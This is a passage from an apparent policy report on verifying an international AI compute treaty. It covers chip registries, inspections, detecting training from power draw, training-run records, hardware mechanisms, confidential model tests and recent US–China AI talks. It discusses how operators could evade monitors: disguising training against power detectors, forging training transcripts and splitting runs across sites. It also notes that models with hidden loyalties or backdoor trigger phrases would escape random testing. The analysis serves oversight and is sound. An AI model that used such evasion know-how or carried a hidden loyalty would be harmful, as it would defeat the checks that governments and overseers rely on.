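| Inspection and sealing | Serial numbers, logs and the state of the seals | Nobody has moved or tampered with the sampled chips | The layout of the site | Deployable |
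| Power meters | Electricity use, several times a second or faster | The machines are probably training a model | When the machines are busy, and roughly how busy | Prototyped on one chip; simulated for a whole site |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | The traffic fits the declared work | Possibly weights and data, unless a secure device does the analysis | Proposed |
| Training records | Fingerprints of the weights, training data and settings | How the developer made a model, and with how much compute | The developer's main secrets, if security fails | Proposed |
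| Hardware-enabled mechanisms | Signed reports from the chips | Which code ran; some versions also block banned work | Whatever the reports contain | Basic features on sale; secure versions proposed |
| Confidential model tests | Test results | How the model behaves on those tests | Little beyond the results, if the hardware is secure | Prototyped |

### A registry of chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a registry that would record every advanced chip's serial number, owner and location from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors would pick entries at random and visit the listed data centres to check that the chips are there. Manufacturers often burn the serial number into the chip, so inspectors could tell if an owner had secretly sold a chip and replaced it with another. Much of the later work builds on this scheme.

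Owners need a reason to register. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a treaty under which only countries that comply with international safeguards could import the most advanced chips. The registry would come first, then random audits, then features on the chips.

Chips that companies have already bought are the hardest to include in a registry. The registry would have to trace their owners, and Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. Shavit warned that governments may not be able to find some older chips. For new ones, Baker and colleagues suggest identifiers that are hard to copy, and cameras to back up the inspections. People who own only a few chips could be exempt.

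A registry contains nothing about a company's models, so owners should object to it less than to most other methods. But it would give a list of targets to any government that wanted to sabotage a rival's programme. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, despite a similar risk.

### Inspection and sealing

A chip can be where the registry lists it and still have done banned work. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts chips with uranium, whose enrichment nuclear inspectors can measure. Permitted and banned computations leave no physical difference for an inspector to find, so AI inspectors would check that the site's monitoring equipment is intact and then read its records.

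Seals help with the first part because opening a tamper-evident seal leaves damage that an inspector can see, although the seal does not keep anyone out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, also uses tamper-evident cameras and inspects buildings during construction so that nobody can add a hidden room. Baker and colleagues would use both methods at data centres. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines each of the agency's tools to see which could work for AI.

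Some governments will not want foreign inspectors near their most sensitive computers. Shavit suggests that the owner could remove the storage drives from the servers inspectors select and send those servers to a neutral site. An inspector there would check the serial number, read the chip's log and look for signs of tampering. The servers would need seals before the owner learned which ones the inspectors had picked, so that the owner would not have time to remove evidence.

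### How many chips to check

Inspectors do not have to look at every chip. Suppose that a share *f* of a country's chips has broken the rules and inspectors check *n* chips at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on an innocent chip, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one guilty chip is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips violate the rules and inspectors check 300, the chance of missing every violation is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so they have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The formula does not include the total number of chips, so 300 checks work about as well for a million chips as for 50,000. The share in violation matters much more. If it were 0.1%, the same 300 checks would catch a violation only 26% of the time, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance.

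The formula makes several assumptions:

- the inspectors choose at random from a complete list, and the owner cannot predict or influence the choice;
- the owner cannot swap a chip or erase its log before the check;
- a check always recognises a guilty chip;
- the sample is a small part of the total (if it is a large part, the true chance is somewhat higher).

If a check detected a chip used in a violation only half the time, the chance of 300 checks finding at least one would fall from 95% to 78%. If the owner had left those chips off the list, the chance would be zero.

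A treaty would ban training runs above a certain size, so drafters have to work out what share of the chips such a run would need. Shavit does this by replacing *f* with:

H ÷ (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−r × m))

The first part is the share of chips in use. H is the amount of computing in FLOP, *a* is the FLOP one chip can perform in a day, T is the number of days, and C is the number of chips the country owns. The second part is the chance that a chip involved in the run has saved at least one record of it during a monitoring period of *m* days, given an average of *r* records a day. With one record every ten days and a 30-day period, that chance is 95%.

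Suppose a country has a million H100 chips and a limit of 10^27 FLOP, as in Forethought's draft treaty. A record from early in a run doesn't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped before the limit. Shavit therefore counts only records from the second half of a run twice the size of H, so H has to be 5×10^26 FLOP to catch runs of 10^27. About 15,900 chips running at full nominal speed could do 5×10^26 FLOP in a year. This is 1.6% of the country's total, or 1.5% after allowing for chips without a record. About 152 checks over the year would then give a 90% chance of catching the run. Real chips run more slowly, so the developer would need more of them and would be easier to catch. Using fewer chips for longer would hardly help the developer, because inspectors would have more time to find them.

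Lower limits take far more checks to enforce. Shavit estimated that catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take 232,000 checks a year, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. On the same assumptions, the limit of 10^24 FLOP that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested would take more than 2,000 inspectors. The number of checks rises in proportion to the world's stock of chips, so drafters should repeat the calculation with current figures before they choose a limit.

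### Telling training from other work

A power meter can run continuously between inspectors' occasional visits. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training generally keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, while the load from answering users' requests varies unpredictably.

A training run also creates a faster pattern in a site's power use, which rises and falls about once a second as the chips calculate and then exchange their results in each step. The rhythm drifts because every chip has to wait for the slowest one. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for tracking this drifting rhythm using only a meter on the supply to the whole facility.

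When the operator made no attempt to hide, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so this rate would produce about three false alarms a day at every site, and it makes more sense to judge a whole day's readings together. The best disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute readings, but the method still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs from a full day's readings, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93–267% more compute to train an equally good model.

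These numbers are encouraging, but they come from simulated power data rather than a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that other work with a regular rhythm would set off the alarm.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software separated training, the ordinary use of a finished model, and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models left out of its training data. They then disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise on software that had learned only from the other three. The software detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48–88% of the time. An extra rule raised the last figure to at least 98%. All the models were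 small enough to train on one chip, so the experiment does not show how well the probe would work in a cluster of thousands.

A verifier could avoid installing probes by using the power and temperature readings that chips already produce. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, did this without slowing the chips. They reached 98.2% accuracy overall but only 43% on their hardest disguised case. The larger problem, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out, is that the operator controls the software that reports the readings. The operator could invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work. An outside probe avoids this problem, but someone has to install it and protect it from tampering.

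Power readings can show that a site is training something, but not whether the training is allowed. They would be most useful at a data centre that its owner has declared only for running finished models, or at the programme's own site after the board has ordered a halt. If a site may train models below the threshold, the verifier needs a harder method, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The verifier adds up the computation in the declared jobs and compares the total with what the chips could have done. If the declared jobs took suspiciously long or used too much power, the owner may have run something else as well. The estimates are rough, so a small undeclared run could still go undetected.

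A network tap would give more detail. It copies a random sample of the data passing between chips, and a secure computer checks whether the sample fits the declared work. Much of the equipment needed does not exist yet. Manufacturers would have to redesign hardware that sits next to the chips before a tap could capture all the traffic, and the tap is useless if the traffic is encrypted and the owner keeps the key. Owners will also suspect that a foreign tap is spying on them. Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open designs that both sides have examined, with physical limits on how much data can leave the building.

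### Recording a training run

Shavit's scheme would give inspectors much better evidence of how a developer made a model. It works as follows:

1. At random moments, software built into a chip pauses the work and copies the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory.
2. The software calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly be different if any of the weights were different. It stores the hash where the owner cannot alter it. The owner keeps the copied weights.
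3. The developer keeps a transcript of the whole run: the training data, the settings and saved versions of the model.
4. When inspectors find a hash on a chip, the developer has to produce the matching weights and the transcript of the run they came from.
5. A secure computer repeats randomly chosen stretches of the run and checks that the results roughly match the saved versions.

The developer cannot easily pass off a banned run as a permitted one, because a different run would be extremely unlikely to produce the same weights. Failure to explain a hash is itself a sign of guilt. Repeating only samples of the run saves compute, since a full repeat would take as much as the original.

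The last step is the least secure. Repeating a training run does not give exactly the same weights, so the verifier has to accept an approximate match. A dishonest developer might use that tolerance to forge a convincing transcript of training that never took place. Baker and colleagues say that catching such forgeries needs further tests, which they list among the unsolved research problems.

Shavit also acknowledged in 2023 that there was no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing something else, such as simulating the climate. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt from the recording rule, and the scheme could guarantee nothing about them. Gargiulo and Kulp's results suggest this problem is more manageable, at least for one chip at a time.

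A transcript contains almost everything a developer wants to keep secret, so Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier examine it in a small "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The verifier supplies and secures the computers so that the developer cannot fake the results. The developer controls the room and everything that leaves it, if necessary with a metal cage to block radio signals. Only a short answer, such as pass or fail, comes out. Harack and colleagues recommend a similar "mutually verified data center". Harack argues in *AI Verification* (2026) that tools like these could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

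That seems plausible for two governments that both want the agreement to work. They would still have to agree on whose chips to put in the room. A verifier may need the same type of chip as the developer to repeat a run closely, but may not trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Hardware-enabled mechanisms

Shavit's scheme needs a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function built into or attached to an AI chip that reports or limits how the owner uses the chip. The basic requirement is secure boot, which stops a chip from starting with unapproved software. A chip that also holds a secret key can sign certificates stating which code and data produced a model. According to Baker and colleagues, developers have already released a limited version of such certificates as open-source software.

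Hastings-Woodhouse describes two other mechanisms, from RAND, that would prevent banned work as well as report it. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a valid licence. A "fixed set" restricts which chips can connect to one another, so nobody can assemble them into a large cluster.

These mechanisms enforce narrow rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a programmable alternative that could enforce many rules. This would suit a treaty whose compute threshold has to change as training methods improve. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the main parts, including a separate "guarantee processor" and a secure enclosure. Manufacturers could build the system into new chips or add it to existing ones.

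Chips now on sale are probably not secure enough for an agreement between rivals. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's secure computing technologies. Owners usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They therefore see advantages in attaching separate devices to the chips. Manufacturers can design these devices for security instead of speed and get the parts from suppliers the verifier trusts.

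Large-scale cheating also requires people to find the flaw, open the servers and forge the records, and any of them might tell an inspector. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend whistleblower programmes and staff interviews alongside the technical methods.

A mechanism that can block banned work could also be used to shut down a data centre, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. They also describe a weaker version in which the owner issues its own licences and the verifier can see them but not refuse them. That would be a sensible starting point for a treaty, because members could check the licences without giving anyone else control of their data centres.

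### Testing a model without seeing its weights

Members also need to know how a finished model behaves, but a developer may refuse to hand over the weights for testing. Confidential computing lets a tester test the model without seeing the weights. The developer encrypts the weights and the tester encrypts the questions. A chip decrypts both inside a protected area, and only for a program that both sides have already inspected. It then signs the result. The developer does not see the questions, so it cannot train the model to pass that particular test.

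The tester could still try to extract secrets through the answers. To prevent this, the program can release only a pass or fail result and refuse requests for individual weights. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, but the method depends on the same protected areas that researchers keep finding flaws in. Baker and colleagues suggest repeating the tests on separate, secured chips as a backup.

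A good test result is of little use if the programme then uses a different model. The tester should record a hash of the weights, and members should check that the model they receive has the same hash. This would also catch a simple form of favouritism, where one member secretly gets a better version. Baker and colleagues give two related rules as examples. The answers a country receives must come from the promised model, and the developer must have no better model in reserve. A verifier would need good records of all the developer's training to check the second rule.

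Favouritism in the model's behaviour is much harder to test for. Baker and colleagues' examples do not include a rule against it. Testers could ask the model the same question twice with the countries' names swapped and compare the quality of the answers. For example, they could ask for advice on a trade negotiation between France and Japan. Enough pairs of questions would probably reveal a general bias.

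Random questions would not reveal a loyalty that somebody had hidden well. By the sampling formula, if a model favoured one member in only one in a million requests, 300 random questions would have a 0.03% chance of detecting this, and auditors would need about 3 million for a 95% chance. If the behaviour depended on a secret phrase, random questions would almost certainly never find it. Auditors would therefore also have to search the training data, using a complete and unfalsified training record.

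A treaty should therefore include promises that members can check. It could promise that every member gets the same weights or access to the same model, that auditors from several members may search the training data, and that testers will repeat the paired questions for each new version. A promise that the model "favours no member" is not enough, because nobody could certify it. Even with these checks, a carefully hidden loyalty might go undetected.

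### A verification project in a national laboratory

Hastings-Woodhouse would have a special project in one of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories turn these methods into working equipment. She suggests Sandia, which already has a research programme on remote sensing and verification. The project would adapt existing methods, such as inspections and energy monitoring, and develop new hardware-enabled mechanisms. She would bring in Nvidia through a defence contract, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to order the company to prioritise it.

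The project would be separate from the secret core of the AGI programme. Its staff would not need access to the programme's models, so they could work with lower security clearances, which would also make it easier to include foreign researchers. Hastings-Woodhouse names Britain's Safeguarded AI project as a possible partner. She argues that countries have more reason to cooperate on verification than to compete, because they all benefit if everyone adopts the same system.

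China would have little reason to trust a monitoring device that an American weapons laboratory had designed alone, and some allies might hesitate too. If Baker and colleagues are right that both sides must examine every device, foreign engineers should join the work before the designs are final.

Lower clearances would not suit all the work. A team that tests monitoring devices will discover ways to defeat them, and sometimes ways to break into AI chips. Publishing those flaws at once would help cheats, while hiding them from the partners would destroy trust in the project. The partners could agree in advance that a small joint team will keep each new flaw secret for a fixed period, to give the designers time to repair it.

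Rivals have worked together on such problems before. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union held a Joint Verification Experiment to test ways to check compliance with a 1974 treaty limiting underground nuclear tests. In a fairly simple AI version, each country could run ordinary training jobs and other work in one of its data centres, and the other country's team would use power readings to try to tell the two apart. This would give researchers measurements from a real facility, which Kimpson and colleagues did not have, without requiring either side to reveal a frontier model.

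## Finding undeclared work, and how ready verification is

Random checks cannot find a cluster that a government has kept off the registry, so a verification annex also needs a plan for searching.

### Signs of a hidden site

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart propose tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. These sites may be hard to detect, and several could work together as one, but they all need chips that very few companies make. Haydn Belfield compares the AI chip supply chain with the nuclear one in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each dual-use item on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Auditors could compare what the factories made with what customers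 received, and ask where any missing chips went.

Sales records do not show what happens to a chip after the first buyer resells it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025, despite US export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000.

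Even China's total compute is uncertain, partly because outsiders do not know how many chips abroad Chinese users reach over the internet. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that two independent studies arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but describes the figure as reliable only to within an order of magnitude. The November 2025 memo on bridge powers put the total at only 231,000.

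Satellite images can show construction, power lines and cooling equipment, and infrared images can show waste heat. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends satellite images as one independent layer among several. Epoch AI uses satellite images to map data centres and warns that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of compute, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who is using it, because companies sometimes keep rental deals secret.

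Electricity use is another clue, since a grid operator would notice a new customer that drew hundreds of megawatts. But a government that wants to cheat may control the grid's records, and a site with its own generators might not appear in them. Heavy industry also uses a lot of power, so investigators can use high demand only to decide where to look.

Intelligence agencies can search for undeclared work without the other side's permission, using informants, intercepted messages and hacking. Baker and colleagues point out that third parties find this evidence harder to check. An agency may also be unwilling to publish it, because that could expose the source.

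A secret project needs engineers, electricians and guards, any of whom might report it. A treaty could give them a confidential way to contact the verifying body, protection for their families and a right to settle abroad. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes ready to use, but think their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A small, carefully chosen team in a country that punishes informers might stay silent for years.

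### What a run of 10^27 FLOP would need

The size of the run determines how visible it is. Forethought's draft treaty requires permission for training above 10^27 FLOP. If each chip does 4×10^14 useful operations per second, as an H100 might, finishing in 90 days would take:

10^27 ÷ (4×10^14 × 90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 320,000 chips.

At $30,000 each, the chips would cost nearly $10 billion. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the run would need about 450 megawatts.

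Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are about twice as fast, so only about half as many are needed. Leicht's budget for a public frontier model implies 1.7 to 2 kilowatts per chip. The table uses 1.8 kilowatts and also includes the case of a developer willing to wait a year.

| Chip | Length of run | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 90 days | 320,000 | 450 MW |
| H100 | One year | 79,000 | 110 MW |
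| Blackwell | 90 days | 160,000 | 290 MW |
| Blackwell | One year | 40,000 | 70 MW |

A single site of 290 or 450 MW would be hard to hide from satellites. The year-long run on Blackwell chips is more worrying, because it would fit in one data centre below 100 MW. But the finished model might be out of date, and staff would have a year in which they could reveal the project.

A registry that covered only new chips would miss all existing ones, including older chips that still matter. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* (2025) reports that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still mainly used chips of the H100's generation in December 2025. It expected those chips to stay highly useful for frontier work throughout 2026. The smuggled chips that Epoch AI can document would nearly be enough for the 90-day run, although a government would first have to collect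 them from their current owners.

### Why a compute limit weakens

A fixed FLOP limit weakens as training methods improve, as Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous value each year. After two years, a level that once took 10^27 FLOP would take about 1.1×10^26. That training run would stay within the limit and need 36,000 H100s and 50 MW for 90 days. After four years, 4,000 chips and less than 6 MW would be enough.

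In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that once this trend makes it possible to train a dangerous model on a university's computers, countries that distrust each other can no longer make a deal, because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers.

The members could keep lowering the limit, or they could restrict research into better methods. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous research, while leaving current, beneficial uses of AI alone. Keeping track of chips can help enforce the limits on training, but a ban on research is harder to check because a researcher can test an idea on a few chips and remember the result.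 Verifiers would therefore depend heavily on interviews and informants.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, the scenario that Alexander's post introduces, as a recommended course for a US–China agreement. Plan A instead holds back new training methods but lets the stock of monitored chips grow. The reasoning is that methods, unlike chips, leak to secret projects, so a large legal stock of chips would keep legal projects far ahead of any cheat.

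The researcher Tom Davidson objects that the extra chips would be "dry tinder", because their owners could quickly switch them to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's creators, takes the objection seriously and accepts that a version based on limiting compute would be easier to enforce. That version looks better for a first agreement between rivals, since that is the agreement most likely to collapse.

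The second weakness is that a developer can spread the work over many sites. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes research by Google DeepMind that made training across separate data centres use the network about 100 times more efficiently. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips might together do a large run. The 90-day run on H100s would then need 64 sites of about 7 MW each, and none would stand out in a satellite image.

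At known sites, the verifier could limit how fast groups of chips communicate. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry answers to users' text requests but not the much larger exchanges that training requires. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, describe a way to detect developers who split up their work to avoid regulation, based on what cloud providers can realistically observe. That would help against a company renting chips, but a government with its own secret data centres has no cloud provider to report it.

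Developers can also improve a model after the main training run by training it further on particular tasks or letting it reason for longer before it answers. Scher and Thiergart accept that future agreements may have to cover these stages too. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* similarly concludes that checking total training FLOP will probably not be enough by itself.

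Someone who steals a model's weights can skip the main training run, so the treaty should count all the compute used to make a model, including compute used by an earlier owner. It should also treat the theft as a violation, since a hidden site might use stolen weights without ever training anything. For the programme's own models, Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to keep the weights inside one data centre, which verifiers would watch closely.

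### How much could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project estimates that under Plan A, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the agreement. This 80% interval, quoted in a reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes that both governments carry out their plans competently. It measures how much compute China could hide, which is different from the chance of catching a secret project.

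The same reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in under three weeks. But chips are easier to hide than to run undetected, since 1.5 million H100s would draw about 2 gigawatts, as much as twenty 100 MW sites. The author replies that the median does not yet account for detection after the diversion.

Supporters of the plan therefore do not claim that it would prevent every violation. Alexander says 98.5% of existing chips are traceable, and reports the group's calculation that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to produce a decisive military advantage. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, say about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that owners could declare. These figures all concern the same plan, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The decade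 figure is the least certain because it depends on how well the members keep new methods from reaching the secret project.

An imperfect system can still deter cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* borrows a rule from cryptography under which cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than the expected gain. If the penalty were five times the gain, a chance of detection above 20% would be enough.

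Several weak detection methods can be strong in combination. If five methods each had a 20% chance of exposing a project, and worked independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The chance of exposure also grows over time, so 5% each month becomes 46% over a year. Real methods are less independent than this. For example, a government that silences its engineers may also be good at falsifying its electricity records.

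The rule is weakest when a government expects a very large gain from cheating. A government that expected superintelligence to make it permanently dominant might accept almost any penalty, particularly if it thought it would finish before anyone could respond. The other members would then have to detect the project early enough to stop it, so a treaty should set its inspection intervals accordingly.

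### What could start within weeks

| Time needed | Methods | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks, once governments agree | Visits to count chips and install cameras; staff interviews; a reporting line for informants; satellite images; intelligence | Permission to enter, and enough trained inspectors |
| Perhaps one to two years | Power sensors, some network taps, jointly guarded computers that check training records, and some devices fitted to existing chips | Testing against determined attackers |
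| Several years | Chips that securely report their own location and work | New designs, and waiting for old chips to wear out |
| Unknown | Tests that reliably show whether an advanced model is safe | The science is immature |

Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately, while most other methods need years of research and development. They estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one type of flexible hardware-enabled mechanism in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. In 2026, Alexander estimated that the monitoring technology in Plan A would take one to two years. He helped write the plan and has recommended grants to groups building the equipment, so he may be biased towards optimism.

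Verification equipment is still at an early stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) describes two projects from that summer. Amodo, a hardware company, was building a pilot that uses network taps to check the work of a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips by repeating parts of it. The start-up Lucid Computing was running a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team was trying to defeat the monitoring and publishing both the failures and the successes. A network of data centres contains thousands of such racks, so most of the scaling up remains to be done.

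Money is probably a smaller problem than time. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware for Plan A would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that each new data centre would cost perhaps 0.1–1% more. The institutions could take longer to set up than the devices, since Belfield expects those he proposes to take years or even decades. A government can shorten the wait by training inspectors and agreeing rules for site visits before any treaty exists.

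### Managing without mature technology

Scher and Thiergart argue that closer access can often substitute for missing technology. Joint staffing is the most direct way to provide that access. Engineers from each member would work at the others' largest data centres around the clock, watch what enters and leaves, and compare the work schedule with the machines' activity. The host would worry about spying, so the visitors might be allowed to see the logs and power readings but not the code or weights. Joint staffing could not reveal a site the host had never declared.

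Under Plan A, the United States and China would move nearly all their AI chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could enter. A smaller programme could move only its largest training runs to a single shared site that all the members help to guard. This would leave fewer buildings to watch, but the host state would have more to gain by seizing the site.

Commitments can also be short and renewable. Two governments might promise not to exceed the limit for six months, and renew the promise only if both had allowed the agreed inspections. A country that doubted the evidence would soon be free to leave, which could make it more willing to join. But every renewal is a chance for the agreement to fail. Alexander notes that the START nuclear treaties lasted for decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. It would be safer to make only the limit temporary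 and keep the inspectors and communication channels permanent, so that the members don't lose them in a dispute over one renewal.

Wider safety margins allow for measurement errors. If members thought the danger began at 10^27 FLOP, and their estimates of a site's work could be wrong by a factor of three, they should set the legal limit at about 3×10^26. The lower limit would restrict more commercial models, including some that nobody considers dangerous. A margin also doesn't help find hidden sites, so it works best alongside a search for undeclared chips.

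### How far governments have gone

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

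The signatories wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, not an immediate slowdown. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers reach a specified level of capability. Amodo responded with examples of claims that its equipment might help to prove, such as that a data centre runs only finished models, or that the model in use has passed certain tests. It asked governments and companies which claims mattered most, because some tools can check only one. A pre-drafted design could rank these claims by priority in its verification annex.

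The United States and China have started talking, but have not announced a verification system. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House expected to meet by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant at the time to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

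On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in control. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relied on China's official news agency. Trump opposed global AI regulation the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

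Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

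The guardrails could become a significant change in American policy, since Trump had long argued that regulation would help China. But these accounts of the meeting mention no compute limit, chip registry or inspections, and an incident channel depends on each government choosing to report. Trade policy is also straining relations between the two countries. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. The rule might help American officials see who uses those chips, but China has little reason to help enforce a restriction it did not agree to.

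## How a design is drafted, tested and kept ready before a crisis

President Trump announced joint guardrails for AI in November 2026 without describing them, leaving officials to write the content afterwards. Governments often make a decision at a summit or in an emergency, and the people who have to carry it out then look for a design they can use. They will probably do better if somebody has already drafted one.

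### The argument from timing

Forethought's draft treaty supports an international AGI project only tentatively, but argues more confidently for working out the best version in advance, because leaders may start one suddenly whether or not it is a good idea. Even an opponent of the project could accept this argument, since a badly designed project would probably be worse than a well-designed one.

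The value of preparing depends on how likely such a change of mood is. Forethought considers two situations. In the first, American leaders think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet. In the second, they take seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which training methods might become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. Leaders are more likely to found the project in the second situation, but the author thinks the first is more likely. Because a design may well never be used, a small permanent team is easier to justify than a large one.

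The draft treaty does not have even a small team to maintain it. Its author did not plan to continue the line of research it belonged to, so nobody had undertaken to fix the gaps in its voting rules.

Brundage's phrase "policy readiness level" resembles "technology readiness level", NASA's nine-step scale for rating equipment, from a basic idea to something proven in space, but he doesn't define a scale of his own. When students at Berkeley asked him why a CERN for AI was controversial, he talked about the interests it might threaten. He later decided this answer was wrong and blamed the lack of a detailed plan that suited the incentives of companies and states. He considered founding an organisation to fix this.

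His first answer deserves more credit than he gives it. A detailed plan can offer a reluctant government more money or votes, or correct a mistaken fear. It cannot help much if the government's real objection is to the goal, and there are historical examples of both situations.

### Four earlier plans

In April 2008, five months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, US Treasury officials Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel wrote a memo known as the "Break the Glass" plan. It proposed asking Congress for temporary authority to buy up to $500 billion of mortgage-related assets from banks. The Treasury would buy them at auction and hire private firms to manage them. The memo also described three alternatives: insuring the assets, refinancing homeowners' loans through a federal agency, and buying shares in the banks. The Treasury didn't ask for the money that spring because Congress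 was very unlikely to agree.

After Lehman failed in September 2008, the Treasury asked for $700 billion to buy mortgage assets. Its first bill was three pages long and would have stopped courts from reviewing its decisions. The House of Representatives rejected a longer version on 29 September, and Congress passed an amended one on 3 October. Eleven days later the Treasury announced that it would put up to $250 billion into bank shares. In November it dropped the plan to buy mortgage assets.

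The memo's main proposal shaped the request to Congress, while one of its alternatives became the first large use of the money, because the law was broad enough to allow the switch. Kashkari ran the resulting programme, so the person choosing among the options knew the reasoning behind them. But the months of preparation had not produced a bill that Congress would accept, and the Treasury lost two weeks in the middle of a panic as a result.

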